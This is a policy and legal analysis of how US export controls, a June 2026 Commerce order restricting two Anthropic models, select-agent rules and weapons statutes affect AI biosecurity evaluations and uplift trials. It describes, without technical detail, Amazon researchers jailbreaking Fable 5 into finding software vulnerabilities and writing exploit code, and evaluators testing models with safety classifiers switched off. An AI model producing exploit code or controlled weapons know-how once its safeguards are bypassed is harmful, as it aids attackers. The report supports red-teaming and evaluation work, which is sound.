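- management commitment to following the rules
- physical security
- information security
- screening of personnel
- training
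- self-evaluation

Just Security suggests that AI companies adapt these plans by logging how employees use internal models. In the California office, a plan for the Toxin T item might keep the answer key and all raw transcripts in a folder that only the citizen and the green-card holder can open. They would read each new answer first and pass on whatever is not controlled. The plan lets the foreign colleagues stay on the project, but it does not authorise them to see controlled answers. It also slows grading, because two people must first sort answers that all five could otherwise have graded.

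A developer can avoid licences altogether by using only US persons, but then it loses foreign specialists. Some organisations may use only citizens, which excludes green-card holders and refugees for no benefit under export law and may invite a discrimination claim. The EAR do not prohibit or regulate the hiring of foreign nationals, according to the FAQs, but they may affect what a new colleague can read.

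A wilful violation of the EAR or the ITAR carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The civil maximum for each EAR violation, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, is $300,000, adjusted upwards for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The ITAR's civil maximum is more than $1.2 million. A team that emails one controlled transcript to three unauthorised colleagues may have committed three violations.

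### The rule on Americans' own activities

Even an all-American team has to consider the EAR, which bar US persons anywhere in the world from providing services they know may assist the making of biological weapons. This rule also counts anyone physically in the United States as a US person, so it covers all five people in the office.

Suppose the US citizen gets a model to describe how someone might modify Organism X for use as a weapon. A prosecutor could argue that the answer is part of a design, that she asked for it deliberately and that the rule requires only that her service "may" assist. She could reply that there was no weapons project to assist and that she was testing what the model would reveal so that its developer could fix it.

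Her reading is the more natural one, but without written confirmation from BIS, the tester would bear the consequences of a mistake, possibly including prison. Researchers who fear that may not press a model hard enough to find out what it can do. A cautious lawyer can deal with deemed exports by restructuring the team, but that would not remove this fear, because the purpose of the test is to elicit the dangerous answer.

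### The argument that the rules weaken evaluations

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that export controls may increase the danger they are meant to reduce. They cite a paper in *Science* to show what foreign experts contribute to biosecurity. Researchers at American, British and Swiss institutions found ways of using AI to get past the safety screening of DNA orders, and helped to fix them. If sharing information with such people requires a licence that takes longer than the evaluation, a company has to delay its model, exclude the experts, leave out the questions that require the licence, or risk breaking the law. Without those experts or questions, the test could miss a dangerous ability, and the model would reach users around the world as soon as the company released it.

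The rules can also slow down fixing a model after a test. An engineer trying to stop the model from giving a controlled answer may need to see that answer, so the same restrictions apply.

The strength of the argument depends on the item. Bloomfield and colleagues mention experts from countries such as Canada, the United Kingdom and the members of the European Union. Since December 2023, the EAR have let Australia Group nationals receive most know-how about listed pathogens without a licence, and the authors acknowledge that this may be enough for many teams. A Canadian could receive one of their examples, unpublished know-how about producing Nipah virus, without a licence, but would need one for their ricin example because ricin is one of the two toxins the exemption doesn't cover.

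Their argument is much stronger for questions about turning an agent into a weapon, which are more likely to involve the ITAR. A good answer from a model would also be most alarming on these questions. A team could therefore have its best foreign experts grade hundreds of routine laboratory questions, but need government permission before showing them the few answers about weapons.

The argument is also strong for some engineers. Foreign nationals are a substantial part of the technical workforce at American AI companies, according to Just Security, and some come from countries outside the Australia Group. A company may find it easier to include a British virologist in an evaluation than the Chinese engineer who maintains the testing software.

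### Has any evaluation been delayed or narrowed?

In a public letter of 27 October 2025 to Michael Kratsios, who directed the White House science office, OpenAI's Lehane listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". He requested general authorisations that would cover work with "vetted personnel". Bloomfield and colleagues treat the letter as a sign that the obstacles are real.

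The request is fairly weak evidence because it is one bullet point in an 11-page letter mainly about electricity and industrial policy, and it comes from a company that would benefit from lighter regulation. Neither the letter nor the article names an evaluation that export controls delayed or narrowed, and no public account appears to identify one.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, comes closest to providing evidence of narrowing. It describes how the ITAR complicate red-teaming and reports that "many labs avoid this problem by red teaming information that is not controlled". If that is accurate, companies were already choosing their questions to fit the law. But the proceedings do not name the companies or give the number of questions they dropped, and some may have replaced a controlled question with an uncontrolled one that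 worked nearly as well. The change of December 2023 affected the EAR but not the ITAR, so the date of the proceedings matters less than it otherwise would.

The lack of a documented case is not strong evidence that the rules do no harm. A delay might show up in a release schedule, but if the rules keep someone from writing a question, there is no record of it. Companies also have little reason to announce that their safety tests avoided the most dangerous subjects, and even less to admit that they showed controlled answers to foreign staff without permission.

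However, SecureBio finished its GPT-6.2 Astra assessment in 18 days while following export law. American developers have also worked with Britain's AI safety institute, so the rules do not prevent all testing by foreigners. Neither example shows what the testers left out or whom they kept from seeing the results. BIS approved every application in 2021, but that record is also of limited use because it covers physical goods as well as know-how and does not include waiting times.

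Developers could settle much of the question of how far the rules hinder testing by reporting, for each evaluation, how many items they withheld from foreign graders and how many days they waited for authorisation. Without such figures, it is reasonable to believe that the rules narrow tests of military agents and exclude some foreign staff. The 2023 change makes it harder to believe that they seriously obstruct ordinary biological testing with allied experts.

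### The case for keeping controls

The clearest reason to keep controls is that an evaluation can produce dangerous information. An evaluator may use a model with its filters off, ask experts to push it as far as they can, and save everything it writes. Many of the people best able to judge those answers are also best able to use them. Before a transcript goes abroad, it is sensible to ask who will receive it and how they will store it, and BIS's licensing criteria already cover both points.

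Bloomfield and colleagues recognise that developers have another reason to test if they may be liable for giving foreign users answers that contain controlled information. A broad exemption could weaken this incentive if it covered public releases as well as evaluations, so Bloomfield and colleagues want the agencies to make testing easier while increasing companies' interest in doing it.

The incentive to test depends on an unsettled legal theory from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, that a model's individual answers may themselves count as technology. A 2026 essay in the Harvard Law Review discusses this theory and disputes a related claim, that letting someone use a model releases the technology inside it. The essay compares models with ordinary software. The EAR's definition of a deemed export excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person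 can laboriously work backwards from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, access to a model should not count as a release just because someone could copy the model by studying its answers. This argument would not protect a developer whose model gave a foreign user Change C directly.

### Proposals for guidance and safe harbours

Bloomfield and colleagues, who discuss the legal issues more fully in a separate white paper, make two main proposals. The first is for the agencies to issue guidance, which they could do without changing any regulation. The guidance would cover which licences suit an evaluation, including the long-term ones, set up a faster review with guaranteed response times, and give testers the written assurance about the US-person rule.

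The second is a pair of safe harbours, an exception in the EAR and a matching exemption in the ITAR. Approved organisations could share controlled information with foreign specialists without applying for a licence each time. To prevent abuse, the agencies might limit this to people from low-risk countries and require security procedures, personnel screening, regular audits and records that the government can inspect. These conditions would keep most of the checks in a licence application but apply them to the organisation in advance, so nobody has to wait in the middle of a test.

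OpenAI's proposal is broader and much less detailed. It would cover CBRN work and "other sensitive domains", but the letter does not specify who would vet the personnel or to what standard. If each company decided for itself, a private check would replace a government one. The letter refers to "US companies", so it is unclear whether a nonprofit evaluator such as SecureBio would benefit.

The request has two gaps, even for developers. It asks for authorisation of exports and deemed exports, which would not settle whether the rule on Americans' own activities applies to testers. It also names only BIS and DDTC, so a general authorisation from them would leave some nuclear know-how restricted, because the Energy Department controls it under Part 810. In the same list, OpenAI asks the Justice Department for immunity when companies test models for child safety under strict containment, but it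 does not ask for similar immunity for weapons testing.

The safe harbour is the better proposal because it specifies what an organisation would have to do in return. It would be most useful under the ITAR, where there are the fewest alternatives. Under the EAR, a smaller exception for the two toxins and for carefully screened staff from outside the Australia Group would solve much of the remaining problem.

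Neither agency appears to have responded publicly to either proposal by early December 2026. BIS has taken other action on AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe its June order on two Claude models, and in November it issued a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which restricts the supply of advanced chips and of computing power from overseas data centres. The rule's summary does not mention safety testing.

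## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

For 18 days in June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models themselves. Export law usually restricts particular information, so an evaluator can avoid it by asking only about uncontrolled subjects. Under the June order, Anthropic would have needed an export licence before a British evaluator could ask Claude Fable 5 even an undergraduate textbook question, such as what Nutrient N does for Organism X.

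### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located", according to News Times (2026). Under the deemed-export rule, this requirement also covered foreign employees at Anthropic's offices in the United States.

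Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. BIS uses it to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. The requirement applies at once, without the public comment period that normally precedes a new regulation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but has never issued one this broad.

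Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that it will be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

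The second ground fits the order badly. The section concerns a defined set of countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country, so a Canadian virologist needed a licence just as a Russian intelligence officer did. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out this mismatch and adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

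The letter gave no specific reason for the order. An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed it could "jailbreak" Mythos, meaning get round its safeguards, and that the administration had tried and failed to make Anthropic pause the release (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The company was Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). The stated concern was therefore hacking, and knowledge of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons does not appear to have played a part.

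The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later reported that every other model it tested, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models it tested.

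Americans in the United States also lost access, although the order did not restrict them. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

### From partial permission to withdrawal

Stan (2026) reported in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* that Britain asked for an exemption within days and was told there was "zero chance".

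On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, although Fable 5 had more safeguards than Mythos 5. This was probably because Commerce could name everyone who would receive Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5 was for the general public.

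Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier for Fable 5, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, tried both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic says the researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", but gives no test figures. If that judgment also covers the old safeguards, it is hard to reconcile with the department's decision to restrict the model.

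Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

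Anthropic also promised to give designated US government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised them help from its staff and computing power for their research as well.

### Is answering a remote user's prompt an export?

When a person in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model stays on computers that Anthropic controls and the person receives only an answer. Whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on what the law is meant to control. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities: the model's weights, the dangerous content it can produce, and any use of the running model.

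Export controls apply most easily to model weights, because the weights are the technology itself. Ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

The case for controlling outputs is that an answer such as Change C can itself be controlled know-how. Commerce could then argue that if a model's filters are unreliable, a foreign user might extract controlled information at any time, so the only safe course is to stop foreigners from using the model. This argument depends on how reliable the filters were, which Anthropic and the government disputed.

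Commerce could also cite distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese companies do this. Commerce could argue that if access lets a foreign rival reproduce the technology, giving access amounts to handing the technology over.

The critics mainly reply that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and that a user who reads an answer learns nothing about the model's weights or design. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. This weakens the argument about outputs, since users have only potential access to an answer nobody has yet requested. It also weakens the distillation argument, and a 300-question test would be far too small to copy a model anyway.

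BIS's record also supports the critics. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it. The House passed the bill in January. The inference from the bill is weaker than the other points, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has.

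Under the existing rules, the critics have the better argument about access in general. The argument about outputs could justify stopping a foreign user from getting Change C, but not from asking about Nutrient N. Commerce's best argument would probably rest on the statute on emerging technologies, which Rozenshtein had not seen cited when he called the legal framework "at least" plausible on its face. Commerce would still have to show that the statute allows it to control access to a model.

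Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. The case might have settled whether access to a model is an export, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

### Who could run a harmless item

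The letter made the licence requirement for testers depend on who they were and where they were, instead of on the item. The table shows who could use the models without a licence, regardless of what they wanted to ask.

| Tester | Both models, 12 to 26 June | Mythos 5, 26 to 30 June | Fable 5, 26 to 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen or green-card holder in the United States | No licence | No licence | No licence |
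| US citizen at an unlisted evaluator's London office | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Licence | No licence | Licence |
| Foreign employees of a listed partner | Licence | No licence | Licence |
| Foreign employees of any other American evaluator | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Licence | Licence | Licence |

The American in London needed a licence because the letter covered every destination outside the United States as well as every foreign person. In the first row, an American evaluator in Boston could lawfully have run any item on Fable 5, but Anthropic had switched the model off, so the evaluator would have needed a special arrangement with the company. CAISI evidently had one, since it tested safeguards that Anthropic built during the ban.

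Anthropic said the partners it could supply from 26 June were American organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". This description suggests power companies and security firms more than people who test models for knowledge of pathogens.

A first licence can take a month or more to get, and the order lasted only 18 days, so applying for one would not have helped much.

An evaluator could also break such an order by accident. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that indirect use counts, such as when a foreign employee uses an internal tool that passes requests to the model. Testing software passes requests in the same way, so if an engineer had set it to use the newest Claude model automatically, a foreign colleague who ran a test might have caused an unlicensed export without knowing which model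 the test used.

The usual precautions, such as finding a published source for the answer or a grader who needs no licence, do not help against a control on a model. Under the June order, a foreign tester would have needed permission to use the models even for an item about baking bread. The letter covered the models but not everything they had written, so a Canadian could presumably have gone on grading harmless answers that an American colleague had saved on 11 June. The two kinds of control are also independent, so withdrawing the order did not lift the restriction on Change C.

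No outside firm or foreign government appears to have publicly described an evaluation that the order forced it to abandon in June. Britain's institute and several private organisations had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so the order came too late to stop that work. Any testing that the order disrupted was most likely follow-up work, because Anthropic was changing the safeguards while the foreign testers who knew the old ones could not try the new ones.

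### Precedent and later restrictions

The episode shows that Commerce is willing to treat access to a hosted model as an export, and that one letter can end foreign testers' access within an evening. Whether the department has the legal power to do this was not established. The order named two models from one company and lasted less than three weeks. The law firm Mayer Brown considers a broad reading, under which any foreign use of an American AI service might need a licence, and a narrow one, under which BIS was concerned only with these models' offensive hacking abilities. The firm suggests that BIS could give developers more certainty by publishing a control with technical thresholds.

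No second such order appears to have followed by early December 2026. Commerce's November rule on chips, described in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), does not cover access to models. But officials have not given up the idea. In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line and cited the June order as proof that the government would act (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

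The government has also restricted foreign testers by less formal means. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's institute for testing, although similar American organisations had access, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The White House had told American companies to stop sharing their latest models with British safety officials, and it reversed that decision in October after lobbying by a British minister, according to Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. Butcher's account mentions no export licence or published rule. The effect on the institute's testers was much the same as in June, but this time there was no letter that anyone could challenge in court.

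*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recommends that countries without leading AI developers negotiate guarantees of access and keep models with downloadable weights in reserve. A guarantee would be useful to a foreign evaluator if it bound the American government as well as the company, but testing a reserve model would not show what Claude knows.

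## Biological and chemical agents: possession rules and weapons offences

American law on biological and chemical agents mostly restricts physical materials, so it matters mainly once someone checks an answer in a laboratory, buys DNA for a task or asks volunteers to carry out a procedure. Classification and export control, by contrast, restrict information, and the June order restricted access to two models.

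### What the select-agent rules cover

Select agents are pathogens and toxins that only registered laboratories and vetted people may possess. Three parts of the Code of Federal Regulations list them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) administers Part 73 of title 42, which covers threats to people. The Agriculture Department administers *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins*, which covers plant diseases, and Part 121 of title 9, which covers animal diseases. All three have matching sections on registration, access and restricted experiments.

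Part 73, in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, has 36 entries for agents and toxins that threaten people, including Ebola virus, ricin and the plague bacterium. Eight more entries cover agents, such as Nipah virus, that threaten both people and animals, so both departments regulate them.

The rules also cover genetically modified versions of listed agents and some genetic material. DNA or RNA is covered if it can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, or if it encodes the toxic form of a listed toxin and a cell or test-tube system could make the toxin from it. The rules exclude dead agents and small holdings of some toxins. The health department can also exclude a weakened strain on request, but the strain loses its exclusion if anyone restores its virulence.

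A laboratory needs a certificate of registration, which lasts up to three years and covers one location, specific agents and specific activities. The laboratory must appoint a Responsible Official, write security and biosafety plans, and accept unannounced inspections.

Everyone with access to an agent needs government approval after a security risk assessment. The regulations assign the assessment to the Attorney General, and the FBI carries it out. "Access" includes the ability to get hold of an agent, so a technician with a key to the freezer needs approval even if she never opens it. The law excludes people with serious criminal convictions, among others, and most citizens of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism. A Canadian or British virologist can be approved, so nationality matters less here than under the ITAR. Unescorted access to smallpox virus requires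 a Top Secret clearance.

Three kinds of experiment, and possession of their products, need the health department's advance approval: giving an agent drug resistance that it does not naturally acquire, if this could make the disease harder to control; making DNA that contains genes for the most lethal toxins; and combining the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19 in certain ways.

### Materials and information

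Even if Organism X is a select agent, the people who write, run and grade the item about Problem P don't need to register, because none of them possesses the organism. They also don't need to register if the model writes out a virus's full genetic sequence, because the output is text rather than DNA.

Unlike the select-agent rules, which control who may possess certain pathogens and toxins, the Restricted Data rules control information. Sharing a document about nuclear weapon design can be illegal even if nobody involved has any plutonium. The difference is partly historical. Biologists have generally published their methods, and the select-agent rules date from a 2002 law that Congress passed after the anthrax letters, when the concern was who had access to the pathogens.

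One provision of the rules does cover information, requiring a registered laboratory's security plan to restrict "select agent and toxin related information" and files to people who need them for their work. A scientist at such a laboratory may therefore need her employer's permission before turning her notes into a test item.

### Where a test meets the rules

An evaluator may want to confirm by experiment that Change C solves Problem P. If Organism X is a select agent, a registered laboratory has to do the work, and it may first have to amend its certificate to cover the new activity. If the laboratory does not already hold the organism, the CDC or the Agriculture Department must authorise the transfer. The laboratory can then report the result to the evaluator. This process is lawful but slow, and it makes sense only for a few important items.

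Some tests now give a model software tools and a task that may include buying DNA. If the DNA falls under Part 73, whoever receives the parcel possesses a select agent, even if a program placed the order. Tests usually simulate the order instead. The model uses an imitation of a supplier's website, which records what it tries to buy and sends nothing, and a grader checks whether it chose the right sequence. The test computer should have no connection to real suppliers. The result doesn't show whether a real supplier would have refused the order unless the imitation includes the same screening.

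Tests can also use real equipment for harmless steps. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for models that act through software, an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which joined pieces of DNA.

A third kind of test measures whether novices can carry out a procedure. The select-agent rules come close to banning using select agents in these tests, because everyone with access must have suitable education, training or experience. Participants trained to that standard would no longer be novices, so uplift trials have to use other materials.

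### Two laboratory trials with harmless organisms

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, run by the research group Active Site. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All participants could use the internet, and half could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The researchers did not give participants protocols or tell them which materials to use.

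The team used a harmless substitute for each step: human cells free of known pathogens, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, a virus that does not cause disease and RNA for an unrelated human hormone. It also kept the tasks biologically disconnected so that they did not form one working process. These choices made the trial safe but limited its conclusions. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that participants never had to combine the steps, obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

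Only four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The model group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Pooling all the tasks, the team estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

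With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but at the rates it saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* is suitably modest in concluding only that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

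Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested the explanation that the novices lacked hands-on skill that no chatbot could supply, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND. In the DNA assembly task, participants first had to pick the right pieces from a supplied set. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, 56 were scored as choosing correctly in the trial, but many of them had requested extra pieces along with the right ones. The participants' notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method.

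Of the 29 people left who could have succeeded, 12 did, so the success rate at the bench was about 41%, not the 21% implied by the original count. That is probably too high for the whole group, because the 29 may have been the most able participants. But bad advice from the models clearly explains part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial is therefore weak evidence that today's models would not help a novice.

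*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to produce proinsulin, from which the body makes insulin. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 finished all three days' work on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in four.

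The pilot's main contribution is its advice on choosing a substitute procedure. Romero-Severson and colleagues put safety first. The procedure must not use anything hazardous, and no likely mistake should create a hazard. It should also resemble what an attacker would do and be hard enough that few people in the control group can finish it. Proinsulin met the safety condition but proved too easy. They suggest making an ordinary procedure harder with time limits, missing ingredients or mislabelled samples, rather than looking for a perfect one.

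Early sessions in a real laboratory also exposed a fault that a written test would probably miss. A version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none.

### Paper protocols

Having people write a laboratory procedure without carrying it out is cheaper than having them perform it. The procedure can involve a dangerous virus without anyone possessing it, although the written plans may be export-controlled. Britain's AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write instructions for recovering a virus from its genetic material. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, participants with access to AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan compared with those without. The institute had some of the protocols checked in a laboratory to confirm that its scoring was sound, and it withheld the details of high-risk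 tasks.

The open-weight developer Reflection ran a similar but much smaller trial, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Novices used either Reflection's Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3, to plan the reconstruction of a virus, and experts scored the plans against 14 indicators. This design measures how much Beam adds to what people can already get from Kimi K3, rather than from the internet. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

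| Study | What participants did | Without models | With models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Three core laboratory tasks with harmless materials | 6.6% completed them | 5.2% completed them |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Making proinsulin in bacteria, first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| UK AISI | Writing a plan for recovering a virus | Baseline | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible plan |

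Models also have large effects on work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The studies used different models, tasks and measures, so they don't establish that models help with planning but not with physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns against comparing their estimates directly. It recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, which would show where results from a harmless substitute stop being reliable.

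### Chemicals that an evaluator may not make

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons mainly by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine, research or protection, and has a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The Convention also sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, for declaration and inspection:

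- **Schedule 1** has chemicals with little or no use except as weapons, such as nerve agents, and some of their closest precursors.
- **Schedule 2** has chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses, usually on a small scale.
- **Schedule 3** has chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, which manufacturers use to make plastics.

In the United States, a 1998 law implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the regulations for private industry. Like the biological rules, these cover substances, so a question about Chemical K, a Schedule 1 nerve agent, does not require a declaration. Synthesising Chemical K to check the answer does fall under the regulations, which allow private laboratories to make limited amounts for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, but none for protective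 purposes. The Convention confines production for protective purposes to a few government-approved facilities.

This distinction works against an honest evaluator. Someone who makes Chemical K to find out whether a model's recipe works, so that the developer can block it, would most naturally be described as protecting people from chemical weapons, and private production for that purpose is forbidden. A lawyer could argue that the work is research instead, but the consequences would be serious if the argument failed, and the synthesis could kill the chemist. An outside evaluator should treat Schedule 1 chemicals as off limits.

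The evaluator can take the answer from reliable literature, ask a government laboratory, or test the model's recipe for a harmless Chemical L, whose synthesis has a difficult step similar to Chemical K's. If the recipe for Chemical L works, that suggests the model can handle the step, but its recipe for Chemical K could still fail. There is also less laboratory evidence for chemistry than for biology, as the laboratory trials in Gupta and colleagues' comparison of uplift studies are biological.

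Toxin T, one of the two toxins that the export rules single out, is both a select agent and a Schedule 1 chemical. It remains a Schedule 1 chemical even in amounts too small for the select-agent rules to cover.

### What the weapons offences require

Four criminal statutes in title 18 of the U.S. Code apply more broadly than the possession rules. They differ mainly in what the accused must have known or intended.

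| Section | Conduct | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175(a) | Making or holding a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or assisting a foreign state or organisation to do so | Knowledge, and a weapons purpose | Life |
| 175(b) | Possessing one of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies | Knowledge of the possession | 10 years |
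| 229 | Making, holding or using a chemical weapon, or assisting anyone to do so | Knowledge | Any term of years, or death or life if someone dies |
| 832(a) | Joining or supporting a weapons-of-mass-destruction programme of a terrorist group or a state sponsor of terrorism | Wilful participation or knowing support | 20 years |
| 842(p) | Teaching or distributing information about making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction | Intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence, or knowledge that the recipient intends to | 20 years |

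Section 832 also punishes anyone who develops or possesses a radiological weapon without lawful authority.

The biological and chemical weapons offences allow for legitimate work. In section 175, the U.S. Code defines "for use as a weapon" to exclude protective purposes, bona fide research and other peaceful purposes, and the Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* describes this as an exemption. When Congress created the biological weapons offence in the *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989*, it wrote that it did not intend to "restrain or restrict peaceful scientific research". Section 229 makes a similar exception through its definition of a chemical weapon, which follows the Convention's.

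A team that only writes and runs questions hardly needs these exceptions. A test set is not an agent, a toxin or a toxic chemical, so the team could commit these offences only by attempting them, conspiring to commit them or assisting someone else. Assisting would require the team to know what that person was doing.

The exceptions matter more in laboratory work. Section 175(b) of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* does not require intent to cause harm. It applies an objective standard based on whether the type and quantity possessed are reasonably justified "under the circumstances". An evaluator who grew far more of Organism X than they needed to check Change C could therefore be guilty despite good intentions.

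Section 842(p) concerns evaluators most directly because it covers information. It has no research exception, but evaluators hardly need one. An evaluator who sends Change C to a grader neither intends anyone to commit a crime of violence nor knows of a grader who plans to. Knowing that some unknown reader might misuse a published answer also does not amount to knowing that a particular recipient will. The section's requirement of intent or knowledge is much harder to meet than the "reason to believe" standard in the Atomic Energy Act or the export rule against services that "may assist" biological weapons.

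Section 832 has no research exception either, and "material support" includes expert advice. But an evaluator would violate it only if there were a real weapons programme and the evaluator knew about it.

The Supreme Court has also read section 229 narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), it refused to apply the section to a woman who had spread irritating chemicals on a rival's car, door handle and mailbox, because Congress had not made clear that it meant the section to cover ordinary local crimes. The case has little in common with a safety evaluation, but it suggests that courts will consider the Convention's purpose.

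Good-faith evaluation therefore appears to fall outside all four statutes, but that could change if evaluators learn during a project that someone intends harm. If a volunteer in an uplift study tells the staff that he wants to use what he has learned to attack his neighbours, continuing to teach him could violate section 842(p). Courts may also treat someone who deliberately avoids learning an obvious fact as knowing it, so an evaluator should not send dangerous transcripts to anonymous contractors.

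Good records make an honest purpose easier to prove. Hong and colleagues had an ethics board approve their trial and consulted biosecurity experts on whether to publish. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend formal ethics review even for studies that do not legally need it, partly to establish that the studies are legitimate.

### Proposed tiers for pathogen data

Rules that control materials work less well as it gets easier to turn information into materials. Some researchers therefore want to restrict a small part of biological data too. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on how much each kind of data would help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities.

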